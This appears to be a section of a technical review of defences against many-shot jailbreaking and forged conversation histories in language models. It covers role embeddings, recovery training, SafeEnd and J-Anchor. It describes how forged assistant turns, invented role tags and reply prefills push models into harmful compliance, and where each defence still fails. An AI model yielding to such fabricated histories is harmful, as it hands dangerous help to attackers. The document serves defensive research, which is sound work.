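Even if a hosted provider knows who wrote each message, the model still has to use that information. The usual format puts a role tag at the edge of each message but doesn't mark the tokens inside, so the model has to infer whose words it is reading.

*The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that models fine-tuned to tell system text from user text often relied on the type of task or on how close the text was to the beginning of the prompt. More varied training data patched these shortcuts one at a time. Changing the position numbers that accompany the tokens taught the models a clearer distinction. The experiments covered only system and user text, so they support the idea of marking tokens but do not test it on fabricated replies.

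An embedded dialogue exploits a similar weakness. A provider can prevent user text from becoming real role tags and can strip out imitation tags, but the model may still learn an invented tag format from the prompt itself. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that a model's internal representations of invented tags came to align with those of the real tags over the course of an embedded dialogue.

Cem Anil, the first author of that study, proposed role embeddings as a remedy. An interim report from the research programme SPAR describes a first test on Llama 3. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called its embedding. Each layer of the model then takes this vector as input and adds to it, and the running total at each token is called the residual stream. Role embeddings add one more vector at every token to mark who wrote it, which the experimenters compared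 to colouring in the text.

For the two colours, they used the model's own embeddings of the words "user" and "assistant". In the simpler version, they changed only the embedding e of each token:

e′ = e + γ·‖e‖·r

Here r is the author's colour, scaled to a length of 1, ‖e‖ is the length of the token's embedding, and γ sets the strength of the colour. They used a γ of 0.8 for the trained model. In the other version, they coloured the residual stream h at every layer except the last. They also removed the part of h that pointed towards the other role's colour, p. In simplified form:

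h′ = h − (h·p)p + γ·‖h‖·r

This time γ was 0.5. For example, a token in a user message might have a vector of length 10, with a component of 3 towards "assistant" and 1 towards "user". The formula removes the 3 and adds 0.5 × 10 = 5 towards "user". If the two directions are perpendicular, the token then has a component of 6 towards "user" and none towards "assistant", even if the words sound like an assistant's.

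A model needs training to use these vectors, so the experimenters prepared about 2,000 examples. Some contained embedded dialogues in which an invented assistant answered harmful questions or insulted the user, followed by a real reply that refused or stayed polite. The rest were ordinary conversations. The experimenters fine-tuned one copy of the model with colouring and another without it. They used LoRA, which trains a small addition to the weights, and each run took about fifteen minutes on a single graphics processor.

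Before any changes, the NLL of the bad replies fell in a roughly straight line on a log-log plot as the number of shots rose, as in the 2024 study. Colouring without training made the line less steep, but it also made the good replies less probable. Training removed that drawback. Both coloured versions then had flatter lines than the model that was only fine-tuned, and colouring the residual stream worked better than colouring the embeddings. Fine-tuning alone sometimes made the model more prone to continue the insults. The experimenters suspected that the model was picking up Claude's style, since Claude had written both the insulting replies and much of the training data.

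This result is worth taking seriously because role embeddings flattened the slope, which ordinary safety training left largely unchanged in the 2024 study. The experiment did not show that the slope can reach zero, so a long enough fabricated history might still succeed.

Colouring also made the models learn less from examples in a harmless task, predicting number sequences. More examples should make the next number easier to guess, but the coloured models gained less from them than the fine-tuned model without colouring. Colouring only the embeddings reduced this loss but also gave less protection. This would be expected if colouring works partly by weakening in-context learning in general, and not just the model's tendency to mistake a user's text for its own. On ordinary conversations, the coloured models did no worse than the original model, and samples of their writing showed no obvious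 decline.

The experimenters' more hopeful explanation for this drawback was that they had added the colours after Meta had finished nearly all of Llama's training, and with a tiny dataset. They proposed using the colours from the start of instruction tuning instead, which might help the model learn what they mean without disturbing its other skills. They also noted that the model could learn to subtract the new vectors and carry on as before. More training could lead to either outcome, and a small run on one family of models can't show which is more likely.

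### When the mark certifies a forgery

In every attack in the interim report, the invented replies were inside a user message. The user had written them, so the user's colour was accurate and showed the model who wrote them, which the invented labels hid.

Fabricated turns would get the wrong colour. An API that accepts them receives only the caller's role tags, and software that follows those tags would put the assistant's colour on every token of the forged replies. This would give the model stronger evidence than tags alone that the replies were its own past behaviour. Training might even make this worse, because all the assistant-coloured text in the training set was well behaved and gave the model no reason to distrust it. The interim report does not measure this case, so although it studies many-shot jailbreaking, its results provide little evidence about long prefills in the strict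 sense.

In an informal experiment, Pola gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet questions from WMDP-bio, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make biological weapons, after 100 shots of invented conversation. The model declined to answer 1.5% of the time when the invented replies had real role tags, and 100% of the time when the same kind of history had plain-text labels. Pola took this as a sign that Anthropic had trained the model to resist embedded dialogues. If he is right, testing only with embedded dialogues would have made the model look secure when it was not.

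The gap is too large to dismiss, but the experiment supports only a narrow conclusion. One person ran it on one model, which is now old, with one set of multiple-choice questions. A model that picks the right letter might still refuse to write usable instructions. Pola doesn't mention a control using a harmless history of the same length. A model that declines whenever it sees a plain-text dialogue may also refuse people who paste in a transcript for ordinary reasons, which Pola did not test.

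His result suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The provider would sign genuine replies, and the software would give the assistant's colour only to replies with a valid signature. It could give unsigned replies the user's colour, or rewrite them as plain text inside a user message, the form that Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted. Developers could still supply samples of a format if the model learned to copy the layout of unsigned replies without treating them as a precedent for what it should agree to do.

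This would probably need a third colour, for text that the caller wrote on the assistant's behalf, and training examples that use it. A message with a real assistant tag but the user's colour would give the model conflicting signals, and none of the 2,000 examples in the interim report trained it which to follow. Some models may detect a forged reply from its style or content without any such mark, but that protection depends on how well the attacker imitates the model.

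## Training the model to recover after a compromised history

If a provider accepts forged replies without marking them, it depends on the model to resist them, and developers can train a model to do so. In recovery training, the model reads a history in which an assistant has complied with harmful requests, followed by another such request and a correct refusal. Training makes that refusal more probable after that history. Developers normally exclude the harmful replies from the loss calculation, so the model isn't trained to write them.

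Such training could raise the intercept of the NLL curve, flatten its slope, or do both.

### A higher intercept and the same slope

Anil and colleagues first looked at ordinary safety training. They measured the curve at several stages of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample replies, and of reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies and a second model scores them. The intercept rose while the slope hardly changed. They found that an overall shift towards more or less extreme probabilities during reinforcement learning could explain only a small part of the rise.

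Claude 2.0 had been through ordinary training of this kind, and the higher intercept nearly stopped short attacks, but long ones still worked. On violent or hateful requests, no more than 0.4% of its replies were harmful at any length up to 16 shots, but the share was 14% with 64 shots and 39% with 205. On requests for help with deception, the share rose from 0.4% with one shot to 73% with 205.

The researchers then trained the model on the attack itself. They wrote histories of one to ten shots, covering all eight combinations of harmful or harmless earlier requests, earlier replies and final request, and ended each with a good reply. After supervised fine-tuning on these histories, the harmful reply started out less probable, but harmful demonstrations still raised its probability about as fast as before. Good demonstrations stopped having any effect, because the model now gave good answers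 by default.

Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The researchers trained a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family, replacing the usual safety prompts with attacks of up to ten shots and giving harmful replies low scores. The intercept rose again and the slope did not fall, even when attack prompts made up half of the training mix.

Anil and colleagues conclude that none of this training protects a model at every length. They observed the failure for ordinary training but extrapolated it for supervised training on the attack, because those tests stopped at 30 shots and measured the NLL of harmful replies, not how often the model gave them. The extrapolation is reasonable if the slope stays the same, but they report no success rate for these models at hundreds of shots. They also leave open whether a different kind of fine-tuning might work better.

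### A flatter slope on a small Llama model

Christopher Ackerman and Nina Panickssery, who also worked on the 2024 study, report a more hopeful result in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 examples. In some, an assistant answered 8 to 49 harmful questions and then refused the next one. In others, it insulted the user 8 to 65 times and then replied politely. The rest were ordinary conversations and number-sequence exercises, which they included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

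Half of the attack examples used Llama's real role tags, so the model received the same kind of token sequence that a list of fabricated turns would produce. The other half were embedded dialogues with randomly invented tags. These prepared the model for cases where the provider deletes role tags from the user's text (input sanitisation) and the attacker has to make up labels instead.

The table shows the share of replies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate, out of 100 attacks of 48 shots each (28 for the third set). "Sanitised" means the attack used invented tags.

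| Test set | Original model, real tags | Original model, sanitised | Fine-tuned, real tags | Fine-tuned, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, same source as training | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second source | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third source | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults, same source as training | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Sanitisation alone stopped nearly all the attacks with harmful questions, but most of the insult attacks still succeeded. Fine-tuning alone stopped almost all the attacks, which left little for the combination to improve. Still, on three of the four sets, the combination made the harmful reply less probable at the maximum length than either method did alone. A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, mostly agreed, but it accepted 46% of the original model's replies to sanitised insult attacks.

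Sanitisation removes only the tags that an attacker has typed into a message, a limitation these figures don't show. When an API accepts a list of fabricated turns, the provider's own chat template adds the tags, so the text contains none to delete. Unless the provider rewrites the history as plain text, only the columns with real tags apply to a long prefill.

The slope after fine-tuning was close to zero or slightly positive on three sets, so further demonstrations no longer helped the attacker on those sets. On the first set of harmful questions, it was still negative at −0.011, compared with −0.022 for the original model with sanitisation. The fine-tuned model had trained on other questions from the same source, so unfamiliar subject matter can't be the reason.

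Ackerman and Panickssery project from this remaining slope that the fine-tuned model would start to fail at about 256 (2⁸) shots. That would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they give for the model. The projection is rough because it assumes that failures begin when the average NLL per token reaches about 1. The original model with sanitisation was already slightly below that level at 48 shots and still answered appropriately 99% of the time. Even so, by this estimate the defence would begin to weaken within the range that worried Pola.

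They also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's replies as well as the final refusal. This flattened the slopes further, but they abandoned it because the model might learn to misbehave. In another approach, they added vectors to mark who wrote each token, similar to the role embeddings in the previous section. No version of this reliably beat fine-tuning alone, even after extra exercises to teach the model what the vectors meant.

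### Effects on ordinary use

A model that learns to disregard bad examples may also disregard useful ones. To check, Ackerman and Panickssery showed the model up to 64 strings of ones and zeros, each followed by a matching string of "evens" and "odds", and gave no other instructions. The fine-tuned model did essentially as well as the original. But its training had included exercises with number sequences, so the result is weaker evidence that it would still pick up, for instance, a writing style from a developer's samples.

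The fine-tuned model also refused fewer harmless requests that looked dangerous. It scored 7.73 on MT-Bench, a conversation test in which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. The original model scored 7.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

The fine-tuned model did worse than the original in a direct comparison on ordinary conversations from a public chatbot site. Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the original's replies in 53% of cases and the fine-tuned model's in 22%. Neither model said anything inappropriate, but the fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Training on a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations might remove these differences.

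### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ most obviously in the lengths of the histories they used. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten shots and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 65 and tested on up to 48, so they never tested histories longer than those in training. A model could learn to refuse after histories of the lengths it was trained on but still give in after a longer one, and their tests would not have detected this. They reply that the 2024 study saw no change in slope as the number of shots rose into the hundreds. But the models in those long tests had not had recovery training up to a fixed length. If such training does change the slope, the change is most likely to appear just past the longest history in the training set.

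Length can't be the whole explanation, though. If recovery training worked only at the trained lengths, the 2024 curves should have been flat up to ten shots and fallen after that. Anil and colleagues don't describe that pattern. Something else must have made the later training more effective, even at the lengths it covered.

Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the fine-tuned model's ability to generalise to the dialogues with invented tags, and say that without them it did not generalise beyond its training set. This is plausible, since a model that sees many formats can't rely on one format to recognise the attack. The amount of training is a less likely cause. The 2024 study plots supervised fine-tuning up to about a billion tokens, whereas 4,000 examples of at most 8,192 tokens each total no more than 33 million.

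The choice of model may also matter. Swapping the user and assistant tags, translating them, or replacing them with "Question" and "Answer" did not protect Claude 2.0 and seems to have made the attack more effective. On the small Llama model, invented tags nearly stopped the attack on harmful questions. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that Llama was too weak to work out what the new tags meant. If so, sanitisation would protect a stronger model less.

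Arora and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that larger models need more training. They trained small networks on artificial sequences from five sources, then fine-tuned them on one source to suppress the other four. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed which source the network treated as most likely at the start, but not what it had learned about each, so examples in the prompt could bring a suppressed source back. Larger networks needed more fine-tuning to prevent this. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, changed more of what the networks had learned, but it also damaged what they had learned about the preferred source. The largest network had 114 million parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about commercial models.

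The type of behaviour accounts for part of the disagreement. The Llama model improved most on insults. On harmful questions from the training source, the slope still fell after fine-tuning, so the two studies' results on those questions are closer than their conclusions suggest. The difference in how they calculated NLL probably isn't important. The 2024 study summed it over the tokens of a reply and the later one averaged it, which moves a line on a log-log plot up or down without changing its slope.

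One experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers would train four copies of the same small model, two on histories of up to 10 shots and two on histories of up to 48. One copy in each pair would also train on dialogues with invented tags. The researchers would then attack all four with real role tags at up to 512 shots, and measure the share of harmful replies and the slope beyond the longest training history. If every copy's curve turned down soon after its own training limit, developers would have to train at every length they permit. If the copy trained on 10 shots and varied tags stayed flat up to 512, short training would be enough. A small model could handle these lengths, because Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on about 128,000 tokens, and 512 shots would need roughly half that. Repeating the experiment on a much larger model would show whether size matters.

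### Whether short training can protect against long attacks

Long training examples are expensive, so developers would like short ones to be enough. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that they can be. They studied adversarial suffixes, which are strings of tokens that an algorithm optimises and adds to the end of a harmful request. In their theory, a bound on the trained model's error grows with this ratio:

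√(length in the attack) / length in training

By this rule, a defender only has to double the length of the training examples to protect against an attack four times as long. In tests on five open models, training with 20-token suffixes reduced the success of attacks with suffixes of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%.

The rule may not hold for fabricated turns, because it comes from a simplified model that learns a numerical relationship from examples. The attacker in that model can alter the inputs of some examples only slightly and can't change the answers. In a long prefill, the attacker writes the answers, and these cause the harm. The suffix experiments don't test this case, because they involved a single request with no earlier turns. Under the rule, training on 48 shots and facing 256 would give a ratio of 16/48, or about 0.33, which is lower than the 0.55 for the 120-token suffixes.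 The suffix results are a good reason to run the four-copy experiment, but they can't predict its result.

### Consistency training

Consistency training pairs a clean request with a copy containing added text that might mislead the model, and teaches the model to treat the copy like the clean request. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compares one version that works on the model's outputs with three that work on its internal states.

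They used it against reply prefills on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-3-27B-IT. The output version first records p, the probabilities the model gives to each possible first token of its answer when nobody has written an opening for it. For a harmful request, these mostly favour a refusal. The software then adds a compliant opening and looks at q_t, the model's probabilities for the next token after t tokens of that opening. Training reduces the average difference between the two:

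loss = average over t of D(p, q_t)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. After training, the model can begin a refusal at any point in the opening.

The researchers tested this on 50 new pairs of a harmful request and an opening. Before training, the openings raised the compliance rate by 52 percentage points for Llama and 36 for Gemma. After training, the increase was zero for both, though the models may still have complied with some requests that they would have answered without the opening. Each attack had a single opening and no fabricated turns.

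The internal versions had almost nothing to learn from. These models process text from left to right, so an opening that comes after the request can't affect how the model processes the request. Fabricated turns come before the final request and do affect that processing, so the internal versions might learn more from them, though another experiment makes this doubtful.

In that experiment, a user rejected every answer Gemma gave for 20 turns, and its replies became increasingly distressed. Training on outputs reduced the share of highly distressed replies at the last turn from 62% to 0% on ordinary prompts, and from 89% to 0% on maths puzzles. The internal versions raised the share on ordinary prompts to between 85% and 90%. Gautam and colleagues explain that the clean version contains only the question, so most of the long conversation has no counterpart in it. A history of 200 fabricated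 turns would pose the same problem on a larger scale.

This shows that multi-turn training can work over 20 turns, but the model wrote all the replies itself and none of them complied with a harmful request. As a side effect, the training made the model more likely to play a notorious person when facts about that person came after the question. In that setting, its average alignment score fell from 78 to 48 out of 100.

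The researchers' experiment with invented identities is closer to many-shot jailbreaking, because its effect builds up over many examples. They put individually harmless biographical facts about a person before a question. With 32 facts about a harmful figure, a Gemma model adopted the identity 93% of the time, and after training on outputs it never did. The training used only facts about Hitler, but the protection extended to 43 other people and characters, including harmless ones such as Ada Lovelace, so users who wanted this kind of role-play would lose it. The test did not go beyond the length of the training examples, which also contained up to 32 facts. The paper lists only 16 facts for each person, so it is unclear how many distinct facts the longest prompts contained.

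### From one opening to hundreds of turns

None of these targeted training experiments tested a history of even a hundred fabricated turns.

| Training | Lengths in training | Longest test |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues, supervised training on the attack | 1–10 shots | 30 shots |
| Ackerman and Panickssery | 8–65 shots | 48 shots |
| Fu and colleagues | 20-token suffix | 120-token suffix |
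| Gautam and colleagues, reply prefill | One opening | One opening |
| Gautam and colleagues, rejection | Up to 20 turns | 20 turns, with the model's own replies |
| Gautam and colleagues, identities | 4–32 facts | 32 facts |

The zero in the reply-prefill test is the most impressive figure in this group, but it is weak evidence about long histories. One reason is that an attack that rarely works with short histories can still work often with long ones. In the invented example used earlier, a tester who made 50 one-shot attempts on the undefended model would have a 98% chance of seeing no successes and might conclude that the model was safe, although most attempts with 256 shots would succeed. Claude 2.0 showed a similar pattern in real tests, giving almost no harmful replies to violent and hateful requests at up to 16 shots, but harmful replies to 39% of them at 205.

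The two attacks also affect the model at different points. A reply prefill puts words into the current answer, and the training teaches the model to break off and say what it would have said without them. After a long fabricated history, the model starts the answer itself, but the history may already have changed what it would say. Returning to its usual first words doesn't help if those words have become compliant. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that harmful demonstrations make the model's internal representations drift further as the number of shots grows. A single prefilled opening with no history before it cannot reproduce this cumulative drift.

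Some of the protection might still carry over. A model that has learned to stop in the middle of a harmful answer could also stop when it wrote the beginning itself. Researchers could test this by giving the trained Llama and Gemma models 1, 16, 64 and 256 fabricated exchanges with no reply prefill, and comparing their answers with those of the untrained versions.

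## Adding a safety signal when the model answers

A provider can also leave the weights unchanged and, each time the model answers, add text to the conversation or alter the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes and generates text. Recovery training flattened the slope in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, but the tests went up to only 48 shots. Researchers have tested added text on histories of more than 200 shots, so these results are more relevant to Pola's worry.

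### Warnings before and after the conversation

Anil and colleagues at Anthropic tried two additions on Claude 2.0. For the first, called In-Context Defense, they recorded the model's refusals of 20 harmful questions, checked them by hand, and put the 20 question-and-refusal pairs in front of the attack. Against a 205-shot attack, this lowered the success rate only from 61% to 54%. More refusals might have helped, but the researchers considered it impractical to adjust a defence to the length of each attack.

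The second addition, Cautionary Warning Defense, puts a warning before and after the conversation, and reduced the rate from 61% to 2% at the same length. The opening paragraph warns the model that the coming question may be an attempt to trick it into acting against its values, though it may also be harmless, and tells the model to reflect and feel free to refuse. A one-sentence reminder after the final request tells the model to reply only if this does not conflict with its principles.

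The tests ran from 8 to 205 shots, and the warnings kept the success rate low throughout. The paper's main text gives the 61% and 2% as results for requests about deception, but its appendix describes 256 questions from every category of harm. If the appendix is right, 2% is about five harmful answers out of 256.

This is one of the few results for any defence at more than 200 shots, but it comes from a single 2023 model. Anil and colleagues did not test either warning alone, so the closing reminder may account for most of the effect. They also leave the effect on harmless requests to future research. A model that reads a warning about trickery before every question might well refuse more harmless requests.

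### One refusal after the request

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Kejia Chen, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues propose SafeEnd, a defence that changes only the end of the prompt. After the final request, the provider adds one example in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant briefly refuses. The example is the same for every model and attack.

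The tests of SafeEnd covered two small open models and two commercial ones, and another model, LlamaGuard-3, judged the replies. The table shows how often many-shot attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, in the setting the paper labels 32 shots.

| Defence | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 39.5% | 10.2% | 10.5% |
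| Perplexity filter | 56.5% | 35.5% | not tested | not tested |
| In-Context Defense | 55.0% | 34.0% | 9.7% | 9.8% |
| Goal Prioritization | 52.0% | 31.5% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| MTSA | 28.0% | 16.5% | not tested | not tested |
| MUSE | 25.0% | 14.5% | not tested | not tested |
| SafeEnd | 4.2% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 4.2% |

The perplexity filter looks for text to which the model assigns a low probability. Goal Prioritization generates five candidate replies and ranks them. MTSA and MUSE fine-tune the model on multi-turn safety data. SafeEnd did better than all of them, but its large reductions were on the small models. GPT-4o and Gemini had less room to improve because they resisted about 90% of the attacks without any defence.

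SafeEnd reduced the success rate of two gradual persuasion attacks, Crescendo and X-Teaming, to zero on all four models. One of these attacks had succeeded every time on GPT-4o. These results are weak evidence about long prefills, though, because gradual persuasion needs the model's real replies. If the provider adds the example at every turn, it can stop the attack before a harmful pattern develops, whereas in a long prefill the attacker has already written the whole pattern.

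Chen and colleagues found that placing a refusal just before every answer made the models refuse harmless requests only slightly more often. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that look dangerous, Llama's refusal rate went from 9.0% to 9.2% and Qwen's from 19.3% to 19.7%, whereas MUSE raised Llama's to 28.0%. On the similar OKTest, Llama's rate rose from 8.0% to 8.4% and Qwen's from 1.6% to 3.2%.

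SafeEnd also had little effect on tests of long-document reading. Llama's score fell from 28.4 to 28.0 on Loong and from 27.0 to 26.8 on LongBench v2, and no model lost more than 0.7 points on either test. However, both tests consist of questions about documents, so they don't measure whether a model can still follow a pattern in a developer's sample replies, which is the ability a defence against many-shot jailbreaking is most likely to damage.

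The paper labels the two halves of the example "User" and "Assistant" but doesn't explain whether they are separate messages or plain text inside the user's last message. If they are separate messages, the latest question in the conversation has already been answered, and a model that merely repeated the refusal would look well defended. The benchmark scores are evidence against this, because the models still solved ordinary problems with the example in place.

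### Results up to 256 shots

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the length of the attack from 32 to 256 shots.

| Model | Highest success rate without a defence | With SafeEnd, at any length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5%, at 64 shots | About 4.2% or less |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5%, at 256 shots | About 3.5% or less |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7%, at 256 shots | About 2.1% or less |
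| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1%, at 256 shots | About 2.5% or less |

These figures do not quite match the previous table, which lists Llama's 63.5% and Qwen's 39.5% as 32-shot results. Here, Llama's 63.5% is at 64 shots, and Qwen's rate starts at 22.0% and is 39.5% at 256 shots. The previous table may show each model's worst result, mislabelled as 32-shot. The discrepancy affects the size of the improvement at 32 shots, but SafeEnd's own rates are around 4% or lower in both sets of results.

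Qwen provides the most useful evidence that SafeEnd works against an attack that gets stronger with length. As the history grew, the attack's success rate nearly doubled without SafeEnd but stayed low with it. Llama was most vulnerable at 64 shots, so its result at 256 is a weaker test. The two larger models complied with about one attack in ten or fewer, even at the maximum length.

The histories had many turns but probably not much text. For the models whose prompt lengths the paper lists, prompts averaged about 1,600 to 5,300 tokens, including SafeEnd. If those prompts had 32 shots, each exchange took about 50 to 165 tokens, and 256 shots would take at most around 42,000. The tests of SafeEnd did not include hundreds of long, detailed replies.

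The success rate can also stay steady while the attack's effect grows. The NLL of the harmful reply might have kept falling between 32 and 256 shots without yet producing many more successes. Llama and Qwen are open models, so researchers could measure the NLL directly. They could also test attackers who know about the example and write their histories accordingly. Chen and colleagues recommend tests with more adaptive attackers.

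### Activations that drift with each demonstration

SafeEnd came from an observation about the model's activations. Chen and colleagues put 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They plotted these activations on two axes that had been fitted to ordinary harmful and harmless prompts and that separated the two kinds.

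In both Llama and Qwen, the request lay among the harmful prompts after one demonstration. It moved steadily away from them after 2, 4 and 8 demonstrations, and after 16 it lay among the harmless prompts. The model may stop refusing because the request has come to resemble, internally, one that it would normally answer.

The order of the five positions doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that each demonstration adds a small, consistent displacement. If the positions were evenly spaced, the eight demonstrations added between 8 and 16 would together have moved the request only as far as the single one added between 1 and 2. Each demonstration would then add less than the one before, and the drift might almost stop at greater lengths. It might also continue, but the measurements end at 16 demonstrations and can't show which would happen.

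Chen and colleagues also report no comparison with harmless exchanges of the same length, so part of the drift could come from the longer prompt. This is a serious possibility for Llama because, in other experiments, harmless exchanges weakened its safeguards as much as harmful ones did.

### Whether demonstrations act like fine-tuning

The proposed explanation is that demonstrations act like steps of fine-tuning. In real fine-tuning, each example changes the weights slightly, in the direction that makes its answer more probable. According to the theory, a demonstration in the prompt has a similar effect on the activations even though the weights stay the same. Let gᵢ be the shift in the request's activation that a fine-tuning step of unit size on demonstration i would cause. In simplified form, the shift caused by N demonstrations is:

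ΔZ ≈ (η/N) · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here η is the step size. The formula is a first-order approximation, so it treats the shift as proportional to the step. The approximation works well for small changes, but a successful jailbreak changes the model's behaviour a great deal.

The derivation also assumes much of what it is supposed to prove. It defines the activation after N demonstrations as the one that fine-tuning on them would produce, then works out the consequences. Evidence that demonstrations act like fine-tuning therefore has to come from earlier research, some of it on simplified networks, and from the observed drift. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation leaves out details of the architecture and how a particular model was aligned.

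Because the formula divides by N, it describes an average push, which doesn't grow when more demonstrations of the same strength are added. Suppose η is 1 and every demonstration pushes the activation by 2 units. One demonstration gives a shift of 2, and 16 give (16 × 2)/16, which is also 2. To explain why longer attacks are stronger, the theory needs a further assumption, for instance that η increases with N.

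Without the division, the drift would be eight times as large with 256 demonstrations as with 32. That would explain why the attack gets stronger, but a refusal that just cancelled the drift at 32 would be far too weak at 256. With the division, one refusal could be enough at every length, but the attack should not get stronger as demonstrations are added. Neither version of the theory explains both the attack and the defence.

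Chen and colleagues argue that a refusal is much more powerful than a harmful demonstration. Safety training teaches a model to answer many different harmful requests in much the same way, so an example of a refusal should push the model strongly in one direction. This is plausible, but they don't measure the strength of this effect. If it were always 50 times as strong as the effect of one demonstration, a refusal could offset 50 demonstrations but not 256.

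A simplified model in the 2024 study by Anil and colleagues suggests a way out. In it, one part of the network averages information from all the demonstrations, but it also gives some weight to the token that marks the start of the text. The share that goes to n demonstrations is:

n / (n + c)

where c is the weight of the start token relative to one demonstration. If c is 8, the share is 11% with one demonstration, 67% with 16, 80% with 32 and 97% with 256. The attack would strengthen quickly at first and then approach a limit, which a fixed defence could match. This would fit both the drift up to 16 shots and SafeEnd's results up to 256. But Anil and colleagues did not test the mechanism in a real model, and the value of c here is invented.

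None of these formulas explains why the refusal's position matters so much, since a sum or an average is the same in any order. When Chen and colleagues tried three positions on Llama, the attack success rate on HarmBench was 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the demonstrations, and 4.2% with it at the end.

The added example comes after the request, so it can't move the activation at the request back towards refusal, as they describe. It can only affect later positions, including the one where the answer begins. SafeEnd may therefore work for the simpler reason that the model gives extra weight to the most recent text. The results on Claude 2.0 fit this explanation, since 20 refusals at the start had little effect, while the defence that included a closing reminder nearly stopped the attack.

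A single refusal can apparently offset 256 short demonstrations, at least on the models tested. This conclusion is based on measured success rates, and the theory doesn't yet give a reason to expect the same at 1,000 demonstrations.

### Restoring the refusal signal inside the model

SafeEnd works only if the provider controls the text just before the answer. When an interface accepts reply prefills, the caller controls that text instead. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) addresses prefill attacks by changing the model's activations as it reads and continues the prefill.

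They first tracked two signals through harmful reply prefills, one for how strongly the model is inclined to refuse and one for how strongly it registers the request as harmful. Both weakened as the prefill went on, but at different rates. By the end, the refusal signal had fallen to its usual level for harmless requests, but the harmfulness signal was still above its own, so the model still seemed to register the harm when it was no longer inclined to refuse.

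The researchers read these signals with the Jacobian lens, a recent tool that estimates how changing the activations at one layer would affect the words the model goes on to produce. They chose words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and calculated which directions in the activations make these words more likely. They did the same for words like "illegal" and "dangerous". A score of 0 is the average for harmless prompts, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation above it.

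The anchor is the set of scores at the assistant's role tag, which comes after the request and before the prefill, so the prefill cannot affect it. A gate then controls whether the software intervenes. At each of three layers, the software takes the higher of the main refusal score and the harmfulness score, and it averages the three results. If the average is 0.75 or less, the model answers normally.

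If the request passes the gate, the software sets a target for the refusal signal:

target = ρ × the higher of the refusal and harmfulness scores at the anchor

The strength ρ was 2 for one model and 3 for the others. For example, if the anchor has a refusal score of 2 and a harmfulness score of 1.5, and ρ is 3, the target is 6. If the refusal score has dropped to 0.5 halfway through the prefill, the gap is 5.5, and the software pushes the activations towards refusal in proportion to that gap. It checks again at the next token. Once the model is writing its own words, the software intervenes only when the refusal score falls below its anchor value of 2, but the target is still 6. In practice, the software does this for several refusal directions and across many layers.

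With ρ at 2 or 3, J-Anchor's target is therefore a safety signal at least twice as strong as it was before the prefill. Higher values of ρ stopped more attacks but also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

Yang and colleagues tested four small open models on three collections of harmful requests. The short prefill was the same compliant opening each time, while the deep prefill was the first 500 tokens of a harmful answer to the specific request. The table gives the range of attack success rates across the three collections.

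| Model | Short prefill, no defence | Short prefill, J-Anchor | 500 tokens, no defence | 500 tokens, J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1–65.2% | 0–3.8% | 88.0–90.4% | 0–2.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 80.5–89.0% | 0–0.6% | 90.6–94.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.2–79.0% | 0–0.3% | 83.0–91.7% | 0–1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.7–82.0% | 0–5.0% | 81.8–90.7% | 1.0–11.5% |

The direction of the correction mattered on three of the models. Pushing their activations in random directions still left at least a third of short-prefill attacks successful on one of the collections. On Gemma, random pushes cut the success rate on the same collection to 0.3%, almost as low as J-Anchor did. For that model, any disturbance to the activations that interrupts the harmful text may be enough.

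J-Anchor raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0 to 5.3 percentage points. The strongest rival was a version of Any-Depth Alignment, which periodically inserts the assistant's role tag into the reply and uses the activations there to decide whether to stop. It reduced the 11.5% on Qwen3-8B to zero. Which method refused more harmless requests on that model depends on the judge. On XSTest, the first judge's labels gave refusal rates of 21.2% for the rival and 5.6% for J-Anchor, while the second judge's gave 3.2% and 5.2%. J-Anchor did better on most of the mathematics tests.

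### Finding a clean anchor in a fabricated history

None of these attacks included fabricated past turns. A 500-token prefill is long for the opening of a reply, but it equals only five exchanges of 100 tokens each. More importantly, a reply prefill does not change the anchor. The fabricated turns in a long prefill come before the final request, so they can affect the scores at the role tag that follows it.

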